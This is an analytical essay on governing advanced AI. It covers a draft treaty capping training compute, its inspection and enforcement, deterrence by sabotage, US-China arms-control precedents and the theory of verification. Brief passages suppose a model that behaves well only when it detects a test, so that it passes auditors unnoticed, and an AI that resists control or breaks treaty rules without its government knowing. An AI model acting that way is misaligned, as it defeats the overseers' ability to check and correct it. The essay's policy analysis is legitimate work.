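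The United Nations hosts talks on AI but has no power to impose limits. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, along with the scientific panel that later assessed the Hugging Face breach. The dialogue includes governments, companies and researchers, but it excludes military uses of AI and cannot make binding rules. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies at centralized control of AI. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the panel's 40 members in February 2026.

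### Lack of will and lack of means

Much of what the United States failed to do in 2026 was technically possible. California already required companies to report incidents. Anthropic had offered outsiders permanent access, so the government could have required it of every company. OpenAI had monitors it could have switched on for its tests. The companies had already accepted the accord's four layers, so Congress could have put them into law with penalties. The obstacle in these cases was political, because the White House preferred persuasion and senators could not agree on how much power to give regulators or whether to override the states.

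Some of the reluctance arose because neither companies nor governments can easily check whether rivals have slowed down too. Better verification would make them more willing to slow down. The difficulty of checking explains the failure to agree on a slowdown much better than it explains the failure of Warner's bill, which would have applied to every developer of advanced models in the country and did not require China to do anything.

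Even if every senator had supported a strict law, a regulator with the power to block unsafe models would still have needed a reliable way to recognize them. The computing thresholds in existing laws miss more capable models each year. Testing can also fail, because a model that behaved well only when it detected a test could pass a company's internal controls, satisfy an outside auditor and spend 45 days with a federal safety board without anyone noticing the problem.

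## Proposed treaties to slow or stop superintelligence

If regulators cannot reliably recognize an unsafe model, governments could forbid anyone to train a model large enough to be dangerous. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that Yudkowsky cofounded, have drafted a treaty to do this (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). They want to postpone superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades.

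The United States and China would lead the agreement, but every country would have to stop. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries stopped, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

### Limits on computing, chips and research

The draft limits training compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Developers could not use more than 10^24 operations to train a new model, about a third of what DeepSeek's V3 took, or more than 10^23 to train an existing model further. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, they would have to show their code and data to reviewers, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission.

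Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Countries would have 120 days to register these clusters and would then update the register at least every 90 days. Owners could keep running existing models on their chips, while inspectors, cameras and power meters checked that they were not training new ones. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could also require slow cables.

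Efficiency gains would soon weaken a limit on compute, so the draft also restricts research on better training methods, training spread across many sites, and faster AI chips. An international body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough that inspectors could interview many of them and track their jobs. But millions of people have some technical knowledge of AI, and a small team testing a new approach might need only ordinary computers. One precedent they cite is American control of encryption, which delayed the technology but did not contain it.

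One part of the draft is already out of date. It lets people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to speed up AI research much. A year later, AI agents at Anthropic were inventing and testing training methods. A treaty signed now would have to police how people use finished models, which Scher and colleagues warned would require more invasive checks and might become impossible.

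### A secret training run

Suppose a member state hides 10,000 H100s beside an aluminum smelter and starts training a model with 10^26 operations, a hundred times the limit. Scher and colleagues calculated how quickly clusters of various sizes would reach 10^24 operations, and 10^26 would take a hundred times as long:

| Hidden H100s | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^26 operations | How easily others could find them |
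| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Easily |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Probably fairly easily |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | 32 years | With difficulty |

The other members would have about four months to notice. These chips would not appear in the register, because nobody declared them. Investigators could compare the register with manufacturers' sales records, but Scher and colleagues think smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and the records might not show where those went. Satellites can usually spot a data center this size, but a large smelter draws hundreds of megawatts, which would easily mask the 14 or so that the chips need, so Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting every smelter.

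Otherwise, the most likely source is a technician or researcher who reveals a secret program. The draft treaty offers whistleblowers and their families asylum and forbids governments from punishing them. Nobody can say how soon one would come forward. The Soviet Union had hidden its biological weapons program behind civilian laboratories for about 15 years when Pasechnik defected.

Suppose a technician defects a month into a secret training run. The government that receives the report complains to the suspected state, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The draft treaty's Executive Council can then order a challenge inspection, and the state must open the site within 24 hours. If the council decides within a day, inspectors arrive about a week after the complaint, with about 80 days of training left. If they find the chips, the council can demand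 that the state surrender them, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on the data center.

This procedure might work well against a small country, but the United States or China could block an inspection of itself, because they would be the council's only initial members and both would have to approve each inspection. This is the weakest step in the draft. Scher and colleagues modeled the inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. Their draft reverses that rule, and even the Convention's stronger procedure went unused for 25 years.

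If the smelter were in China, the United States would have to rely on its own intelligence. It could take Protective Actions without the council's approval if it had "credible evidence", but it might have to choose between tolerating the project and attacking a nuclear power before anyone had inspected the site. Under the draft, China could refuse an inspection and still claim to be following the rules. Adopting the chemical treaty's rule would help, because China could still keep inspectors out but would then be openly breaking the treaty.

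Breaking out openly would be faster than cheating. The draft leaves large data centers in working order, and a government that expelled the inspectors from a data center with 100,000 H100s could carry out 10^26 operations in 12 days. A country that withdraws is supposed to give a year's notice and to surrender or disable its chips, but a government that was breaking out would do neither. Scher and colleagues considered destroying all AI chips and the factories that make them, after which a breakout might take a decade or more. They also considered switches that would let each superpower shut down the other's chips. They left both out of the draft, partly so that people could keep the benefits of existing AI.

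They concede that governments are not ready to sign and sketch a gradual path toward the treaty. The United States and China would first promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets. The two countries would later warn each other of large training runs, test ways of inspecting chips, and negotiate the limits. Once the treaty was in force, researchers would use the time to work on alignment, and the last stage would be to build superintelligence safely.

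### The price of stopping

A long halt would also delay any benefits of more capable AI. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Scher and colleagues answer that people could keep today's models and the treaty would make exceptions for specialized systems in fields such as medicine. These exceptions would preserve some of the benefits, but not those that depend on more capable general models.

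Whether the delay is worth it depends mostly on how much it reduces the danger. Suppose more advanced AI would save six million lives a year, about a tenth of all deaths. Cutting the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would save, on average, 80 million of the eight billion people now alive, which would justify about 13 years of delay. Eliminating the 10 percent risk that Scher and colleagues say many experts accept would justify more than a century. But if researchers made little progress on alignment during the halt, the delay would reduce the risk very little, and the people AI could have saved would still have died.

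Critics also worry about the power the treaty would give to governments. The United States and China could veto any medium-sized training run in the world, and officials would monitor researchers who had broken no law. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, which would concentrate power far more. This is a good reply to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but it will not satisfy countries outside the council, which would have to trust the two countries much as non-nuclear states have had to trust the nuclear powers to disarm.

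The most dangerous part of the draft is its reliance on force. Scher and colleagues would allow attacks only to stop a forbidden project, and the attacker would have to explain its actions publicly and could not annex territory. Members would promise not to retaliate, but that promise would not bind countries outside the treaty. The attacker would also judge the evidence itself and could be wrong, as when the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that search teams never found. Scher and colleagues think that stating the threat explicitly makes it less likely that an attack will be needed.

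### Deterrence without a treaty

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and technology executive Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the threat of sabotage already exists. A country that saw a rival close to dominance through AI would have strong reason to stop it, first by spying and secretly sabotaging training runs, and if necessary by attacking data centers. Knowing this, neither country would try to become dominant. Hendrycks, Schmidt, and Wang called this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

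Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects requires much less cooperation than a treaty. But AI improves in small steps, and neither government would know which step the other would go to war over, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Sabotage also requires knowing where the rival's chips are, which gives each government more reason to hide them.

Data centers are vulnerable to attack. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, reports that Ukrainian drones hit three belonging to the Russian company Yandex and badly damaged its AI program. But the two countries were already at war, so we cannot infer from these attacks whether the threat of a strike would deter a country at peace, or how that country would respond to a strike. The comparison with Iran is discouraging. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*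 (2026) judges that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to negotiate have not succeeded so far.

### Speed limits and bans

Amodei has proposed three levels of agreement that countries could reach one at a time. They would first ban narrow dangerous uses of AI, then require tests before release, and finally set a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The first level is the easiest to imagine, because neither the United States nor China gains if terrorists get help with biological weapons. Like Warner's bill, testing before release would miss models that companies use only internally.

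The speed limit is meant to address Good's intelligence explosion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of those who build and govern it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and is delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

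If every model helped to build its successor, a 90-day wait would allow at most four generations a year, while a 14-day wait would allow up to 26. Neither wait would limit how much each generation improves. Verification would also be harder than under the treaty, because satellite images can reveal a data center but not whether a company's engineers have started using a new model.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting AI companies set the pace, since Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. A leading company does stand to gain from a rule that keeps every company in its current position. That is a good reason to have someone other than Anthropic write the rule, but not to go without one.

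Others want an outright ban. Scher and colleagues recount that in late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was scientific consensus that it was safe and strong public support for building it. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported on bills in the United States and Britain that would prohibit it. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act now rather than wait for another warning shot.

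The main argument for acting early is that once somebody has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control every copy of it as well as the chips that could train another. But a national ban would bind only one country's companies, so Scher and colleagues estimate that an American ban might gain only six months unless other countries joined. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed calls by world leaders at the UN in September to rein in the race, but thought the situation required practical solutions.

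### Do treaties work only between equals?

Some American analysts think a treaty with China is impossible for now because the two countries are not equally strong. Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in the Biden White House, argued in *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* (Council on Foreign Relations, September 2026) that two rivals had agreed to limit strategic weapons only when they were already equal or when one had concluded that it could not win. SALT II, for example, set the same limits for both sides. The INF Treaty, under which the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States, came after Gorbachev decided that his country could no longer afford the arms race.

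The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a clear counterexample to Mahmood's simpler version of the argument, that arms control has succeeded only between equals. The treaty limited the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy in the ratio 5 : 5 : 3 : 1.75 : 1.75, so Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of the American one.

McGuire's version holds up better. Japan's navy was already taking about a third of the national budget, and the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, knew the country could not outbuild the United States. But the United States, the stronger side, also made concessions. It abandoned a construction program that could have given it the world's largest navy, though Congress might not have paid for all of it. It also agreed not to build new fortifications in the Philippines or Guam, which made Japan safer in its own waters. A weaker power may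 therefore accept a smaller share if it gets something else it values.

The R Street Institute, a free-market research group, treats the same treaty as a warning in *AI Dialogue with China*. It argues that Japan's withdrawal in 1934 left the other navies organized around limits that Japan no longer observed. But Japan had to give two years' notice, so the limits lasted until the end of 1936. Britain began building two new battleships on 1 January 1937, ten months before Japan began the giant *Yamato*. The notice was useful because a battleship took years to build, whereas an AI developer could finish a large training run in months.

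R Street also objects that AI has nothing like battleship tonnage for inspectors to measure. Training compute is the closest equivalent, but unlike a ton of battleship, a given amount of compute becomes several times as powerful every year.

The nuclear record offers less evidence than McGuire's rule suggests. Haynes (2018) counts only seven bilateral treaties in four decades, all between the same two countries. McGuire lists the 1991 START treaty, which set equal limits for both sides, among the agreements between equals, but Cameron (2025), in *Negotiating Primacy*, argues that the United States used those talks to tip the nuclear balance in its own favor.

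### Waiting for a bigger lead

McGuire estimates that American AI companies are six months to a year ahead of Chinese ones. He wants the United States to convince China that it cannot catch up, so that China will prefer to make a deal soon. Mahmood reports that American policymakers want to extend the lead to as much as two years before negotiating, mainly by closing gaps in the export controls.

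Gorbachev's decision is the best precedent for this strategy, but other cases are evidence against it. Stalin did not accept the Baruch Plan in 1946, when the American nuclear lead was at its greatest. Haynes explains that China has long refused nuclear limits because its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. A bigger American lead in AI could likewise give China a better reason to refuse. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agrees that the United States needs leverage, but thinks China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He proposes that the United States threaten to throttle China's progress to win limits on both countries.

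The lead may also be hard to extend. Sebastian Mallaby, an economics writer at the Council on Foreign Relations, supported the chip controls in 2023 but has since told The Wire China that they failed. He now wants to trade them for a joint effort to keep advanced AI from rogue actors, according to Financial Radars' *Op-Ed*. If superintelligence is only a few years off, the United States could spend most of the remaining time strengthening its bargaining position.

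Those who distrust China disagree about what it wants. McGuire expects it to reject limits while it still hopes to win. The National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish American research group, thinks China favors limits because it is behind and plans to cheat. Chinese leaders may also simply fear AI. Mahmood notes that the country's spy chief has called AI a serious threat to Communist Party rule.

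The United States and China can start talks before anyone settles these questions. The Center for American Progress urged both governments to start discussing a slower pace in September, without expecting a treaty. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* warns against treating such talks as an arms control negotiation. Even R Street, which does not want the United States to sign any agreement, favors channels for managing a crisis. Scher and colleagues include such channels in the early stages of their plan, and opening them would not reduce the US lead.

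## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Supporters and opponents of an AI treaty both reason from older technologies. Scher and colleagues modeled their inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, while the R Street Institute drew its warning from the battleship treaty of 1922. The value of these precedents depends on how closely the old technology resembles AI. The table compares nine attempts at control with general AI.

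| Technology | Excludable input? | Could others see cheating? | Who had to agree? | What restraint cost the leaders | Which failures occurred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons, spread to new countries | Yes, enriched uranium or plutonium | Partly | The superpowers, then nearly every country | Little, since they kept their own bombs | Some spread, hidden cheating |
| American and Soviet nuclear arsenals | No, since both made their own material | Missile silos yes, stored warheads no | Two countries | The hope of superiority | Racing, accidents, alleged cheating |
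| Biological weapons | No | Hardly | Every country with the skills | Little for countries with nuclear weapons | All four |
| Chemical weapons | Partly, certain chemicals | Large stocks yes, small ones no | Nearly every country | Little military value, but costly destruction | Some spread, hidden cheating |
| Gene splicing | No | Only in open research | A small scientific field | About seven months | None known in open research |
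| Edited babies | No | Usually only after a birth | Governments and scientists worldwide | Little so far | Hidden cheating, once |
| CFCs | No | Yes, from the air, after some years | Producing countries, then all | Moderate, since substitutes were coming | Accident (the ozone loss), hidden cheating |
| Nuclear power in the United States | Yes, uranium fuel | Yes | One government | Cleaner electricity, mostly a loss to the public | Accidents, chiefly abroad |
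| Encryption software | No | Hardly | Every country with programmers | Billions of dollars in sales | Spread |
| General AI | Partly, advanced chips | Large data centers yes, small ones no | The United States and China, then all | Very large and immediate | All four, with today's weaker systems |

No single factor separates the successes from the failures. Neither gene splicing nor encryption needed a scarce input, yet scientists kept to their pause on gene splicing, while the controls on encryption collapsed. Limiting the largest nuclear arsenals required agreement between only two countries, yet they built tens of thousands of warheads, while every country in the United Nations joined the CFC ban.

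How much the leaders stood to lose comes closest to explaining the results. Governments and companies held back most reliably when they lost little by it, because the weapon was of little use to them, they already had a better one, or a substitute was on the way. American nuclear power fits this pattern because the people harmed by that restraint, who breathed coal smoke, were not the ones who wrote the rules. Few technologies in the table would be a greater loss to give up than general AI.

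### Inspectors who see too much

Two rivals that both build weapons often end up about as safe as if neither had, but poorer. The usual explanation for why they so seldom agree to stop is that each expects the other to cheat. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is incomplete, because a country that means to keep its promise can prove it by letting inspectors in. The problem it identifies, as with the Baruch Plan, is that an inspection that proves a country's good faith may also show its rivals where to attack. An agreement therefore needs enough inspection to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting country would do better by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements.

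They express the first requirement as an inequality. If we ignore a small adjustment for delay, an agreement can deter secret building when

[*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)] × *S* ≥ *p* × *G* − *k*

Here *p* is the chance that a secret program succeeds within a given period, and *d* is the chance that the other side detects a program that has not yet succeeded. *S* is what the two countries save by avoiding an arms race or war, *G* is how much better off the cheat would be with the finished weapon than if punished, and *k* is the cost of the program. The left side is the largest reward a cheat could forfeit, multiplied by the chance of forfeiting it. The right side is the expected profit from cheating.

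Suppose, using invented numbers, that *S* is 10, *G* is 100 and *k* is 1. If the program has a 5 percent chance of success in each period, inspectors need at least a 37 percent chance of catching it. If the chance of success doubles to 10 percent, they need at least an 89 percent chance. Faster breakout therefore requires much more intrusive inspection.

The second requirement limits how much a country can safely reveal. In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspection revealed nothing militarily useful, some level of inspection would always support an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat.

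Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War did not meet the second requirement. The United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its weapons programs, but it was also trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The security service that hid the programs also guarded Saddam, and his palaces were big enough to conceal weapons work, so a thorough inspection would have had to cover both. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at sites connected with Saddam's safety. Senior American officials took this as a sign that it was hiding something.

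The INF Treaty shows how better-designed inspections can help. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. In the second round of talks, the negotiators settled on a narrower scheme in which a sensor at a missile plant would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. But Gorbachev had come to power in the meantime, so the new inspections alone don't explain the agreement. Vaynman's later book, according to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, gives more weight to political upheaval at home, such as a change of leader.

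Inspectors at an AI data center could learn how a country trains its best models, what its military uses them for, and what to target in an act of sabotage. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects chips in military data centers to be especially difficult to inspect, because even governments with nothing to hide may refuse to let inspectors in. The equivalent of the missile sensor would be a device that reported only whether chips were training a forbidden model. If rivals did not trust such devices, Barnett proposes, as a last resort, that each country switch off its chips and let the others confirm that the chips have no power. That would reveal very little, but everyone would lose the use of the AI that ran on those chips.

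### When a weapon looks like a civilian machine

The conflict between catching cheats and keeping secrets is worse for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, trace this to two properties. One is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. If they look alike, inspectors have to look more closely. The other is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. If it is everywhere, inspectors who look closely will learn about much more than the banned weapon. Vaynman and Volpe graded 24 military technologies on both properties, some of them in more than one period:

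| | Few uses | Many uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Military and civilian versions look different | Best prospects, as with long-range missiles after 1970 | Agreements with little or no inspection, as with battleships |
| Military and civilian versions look alike | Agreements on a narrow range of activities with close inspection, as with nuclear energy | Hardly any agreements, as with drones, cyber weapons and satellites after 1970 |

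Space technology moved from the best group to the worst. In 1967 countries agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. The treaty had no inspectors, because satellites still had few uses and American intelligence was confident it could recognize a bomb among them. During the 1970s crewed spaceflight turned to space stations, and other craft regularly approached and docked with them. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons, and failed. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove it was harmless. Hostility alone cannot explain the failure, because the same two governments signed SALT II in 1979.

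Peaceful and military nuclear work are also hard to tell apart, but nuclear energy is isolated from most other industries. An inspector at a fuel plant learns almost nothing about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from West German nuclear companies, but not that they would expose the country's other defenses. Countries could therefore accept the close inspection that nuclear energy requires.

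Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the worst group and expect efforts to control its military uses to fail. But their theory fits AI less well than they suggest. They left technologies that merely enable other weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors, out of their study, partly because countries gain little from limiting them, yet they describe AI as an enabling technology too. They also treat the Biological Weapons Convention as support for their theory because it lacks verification, so even a signed treaty in the worst group is not counted as evidence against the theory.

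A limit on training compute would also avoid the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, since it would forbid large military and civilian training runs alike and inspectors would not have to tell them apart. They mention that the great powers could similarly have banned all motor vehicles in the 1920s and 1930s. This would have made secret preparations for tank warfare easy to spot, but the powers would have had to do without cars and trucks. A compute limit would likewise make cheating easier to detect at the expense of civilian benefits.

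### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

American officials often compare AI to the atomic bomb. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI, and in 2025 the energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that such analogies are misdirecting policy, but she accepts that both technologies give very few people enormous responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. The damage from a missile is immediate, whereas harm from a model comes later, when people misuse it.

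In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) list ten similarities and ten differences between AI and nuclear weapons, and think the differences matter more. A country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium, so inspectors know which steps to watch. No such step separates a model that helps chemists design medicines from one that helps terrorists make nerve agents. Horowitz and Kahn add that even a single crude bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI increases gradually with its quality. They would rather learn from bodies that set standards for widely used technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* compares AI instead with nuclear winter, in which damage spreads unpredictably through connected systems. That comparison may suit disinformation, but it is less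 useful for an AI that escapes control.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) is the most thorough defense of the comparison. It reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz found that researchers often use the comparison in ways that do not require the technologies to be much alike. They adapt theories such as deterrence to AI. They warn against repeating mistakes, such as proposing a Baruch Plan that looks to a rival like an attempt to lock in an American lead. They also use the comparison to make radical ideas respectable, since governments once seriously discussed giving the bomb to an international agency.

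Hatz answers critics who think that listing differences settles the matter well. But her review was unlikely to find the comparison useless, because she included only studies that used nuclear history to make recommendations for AI. Even these studies mostly advised against simply copying the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Henry Kissinger had negotiated nuclear limits as an American official. In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison (2023) wrote that the differences between AI and nuclear weapons were at least as significant as the similarities, but they considered nuclear history the best guidance available. They also wrote that no great power had ever given up a new technology when it feared a competitor might use that technology to threaten its survival.

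The practical disagreement is over what to limit. Klyman and Piliero want governments to concentrate on how countries use AI, much as Barack Obama and Xi Jinping pledged in 2015 not to steal intellectual property by hacking. Vaynman and Volpe also think rules about behavior are more promising than rules about capabilities, but they acknowledge that such rules let countries respond only after the damage is done. That may be acceptable for propaganda or theft, but much less so for a superintelligence, which might leave nobody able to respond. People who fear loss of control therefore have more reason to limit chips and training.

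There may be no need to choose a single precedent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a comparison of AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. That comparison concluded that none fits perfectly and that the most useful precedent depends on which dangers arise.

### Five ways in which AI is different

A trained model is easy to copy. Barnett estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A country that deleted a dangerous model could not prove that it had kept no copy. Encryption is therefore a better guide than precedents that rely on counting and destroying things, such as South Africa's disarmament and the elimination of declared chemical weapons. *Sovereign by necessity?*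 (2026) points out that skilled people can also carry their knowledge across borders. Barnett warns that once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to watch even small groups of chips.

Private companies lead AI development. They built 51 notable models in 2023, while governments built two, according to Klyman and Piliero. This makes the Baruch Plan and the missile treaties weaker precedents, because the governments negotiating them owned the weapons. The CFC ban and American nuclear power are stronger precedents. A government can inspect and fine a company on its own soil much more easily than it can inspect a rival's army, so private ownership does not necessarily make control harder. But companies can lobby against rules, and the government may depend on them for expertise.

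AI also brings immediate benefits. Most of the technologies that people held back offered leaders modest or distant benefits, so the pauses on gene splicing and edited babies are weak evidence of how a government or company would behave with so much at stake. The bans on biological and chemical weapons are also weaker evidence, because countries with nuclear weapons had little need of such weapons. The same is true of the CFC ban, since no substitute for general AI is on the way. Barnett adds that the more people come to depend on AI, the harder it will be to restrict.

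A fourth difference is that AI may speed up its own development. The limits on battleships gave countries years of warning, and officials and governments could revise the rules on gene splicing and CFCs as evidence came in. The nuclear inspection system took decades to build. None of these is a reliable guide to a technology that might change greatly within months. Barnett also warns that tracking human researchers, as the draft treaty proposes, would help much less if AI systems did the research.

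The last difference is that an AI might resist control, which weakens every precedent. Germs spread and evolve but do not plan, and arms inspectors have only had to worry about cheating by people. Coe and Vaynman's model likewise has two players, and a government in it always knows whether it is cheating. With AI, a government could intend to comply with a treaty while its own system broke the rules without its knowledge. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that inspectors have traditionally relied on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that methods for examining the inside of an AI model are not yet mature enough to give conclusive evidence.

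This danger could also make agreement easier. Kissinger and Allison recall that Washington and Moscow told each other how they kept their weapons out of the hands of rogue actors, because a theft in either country threatened both. An AI that neither government could control would give them a similar common interest. But the governments would first have to believe in the danger, whereas the bombings of 1945 had already shown that atomic weapons worked.

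### How much nine cases can prove

The nine historical cases are well known and well documented, but they are not a random sample. Even a random sample of nine would be too small to show which conditions matter. If each of the table's first four columns had only two possible answers, there would be 16 combinations, so at least seven would have no example. The cases are also not independent, since the United States and the Soviet Union appear in most of them, and the end of the Cold War helped shrink the nuclear arsenals and open the way for the chemical weapons treaty.

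A few cases can disprove a claim that something never happens much more easily than they can support one. The CFC ban, for example, refutes the claim that governments can never suppress a profitable technology. Kissinger and Allison's rule, that no great power gives up a technology a rival might use against its survival, fits every case in the table. But leaders faced anything like that choice in only about three of them, those of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. If we treat these as three independent trials, finding no exceptions is compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a true exception rate as high as 63 percent.

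Researchers have tried to do more than pick examples. Coe and Vaynman studied arms races that account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but these came from only three historical settings. Vaynman and Volpe set rules for which technologies to include and examined every technology that met them, but only two of their cases fell into the best group and five into the worst. When they graded each technology, they presumably already knew how the negotiations had ended.

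Putting numbers on such judgments can make them look more precise than they are. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) scores problems by how hard it is to get cooperation on them. It gives advanced AI 3,981, about four times the 1,000 it gives nuclear rivalry. The author assigned the grades behind these scores, and each step up in grade multiplies the score by ten. If each step only doubled the score, the same grades would make AI about one and a half times as hard as nuclear rivalry.
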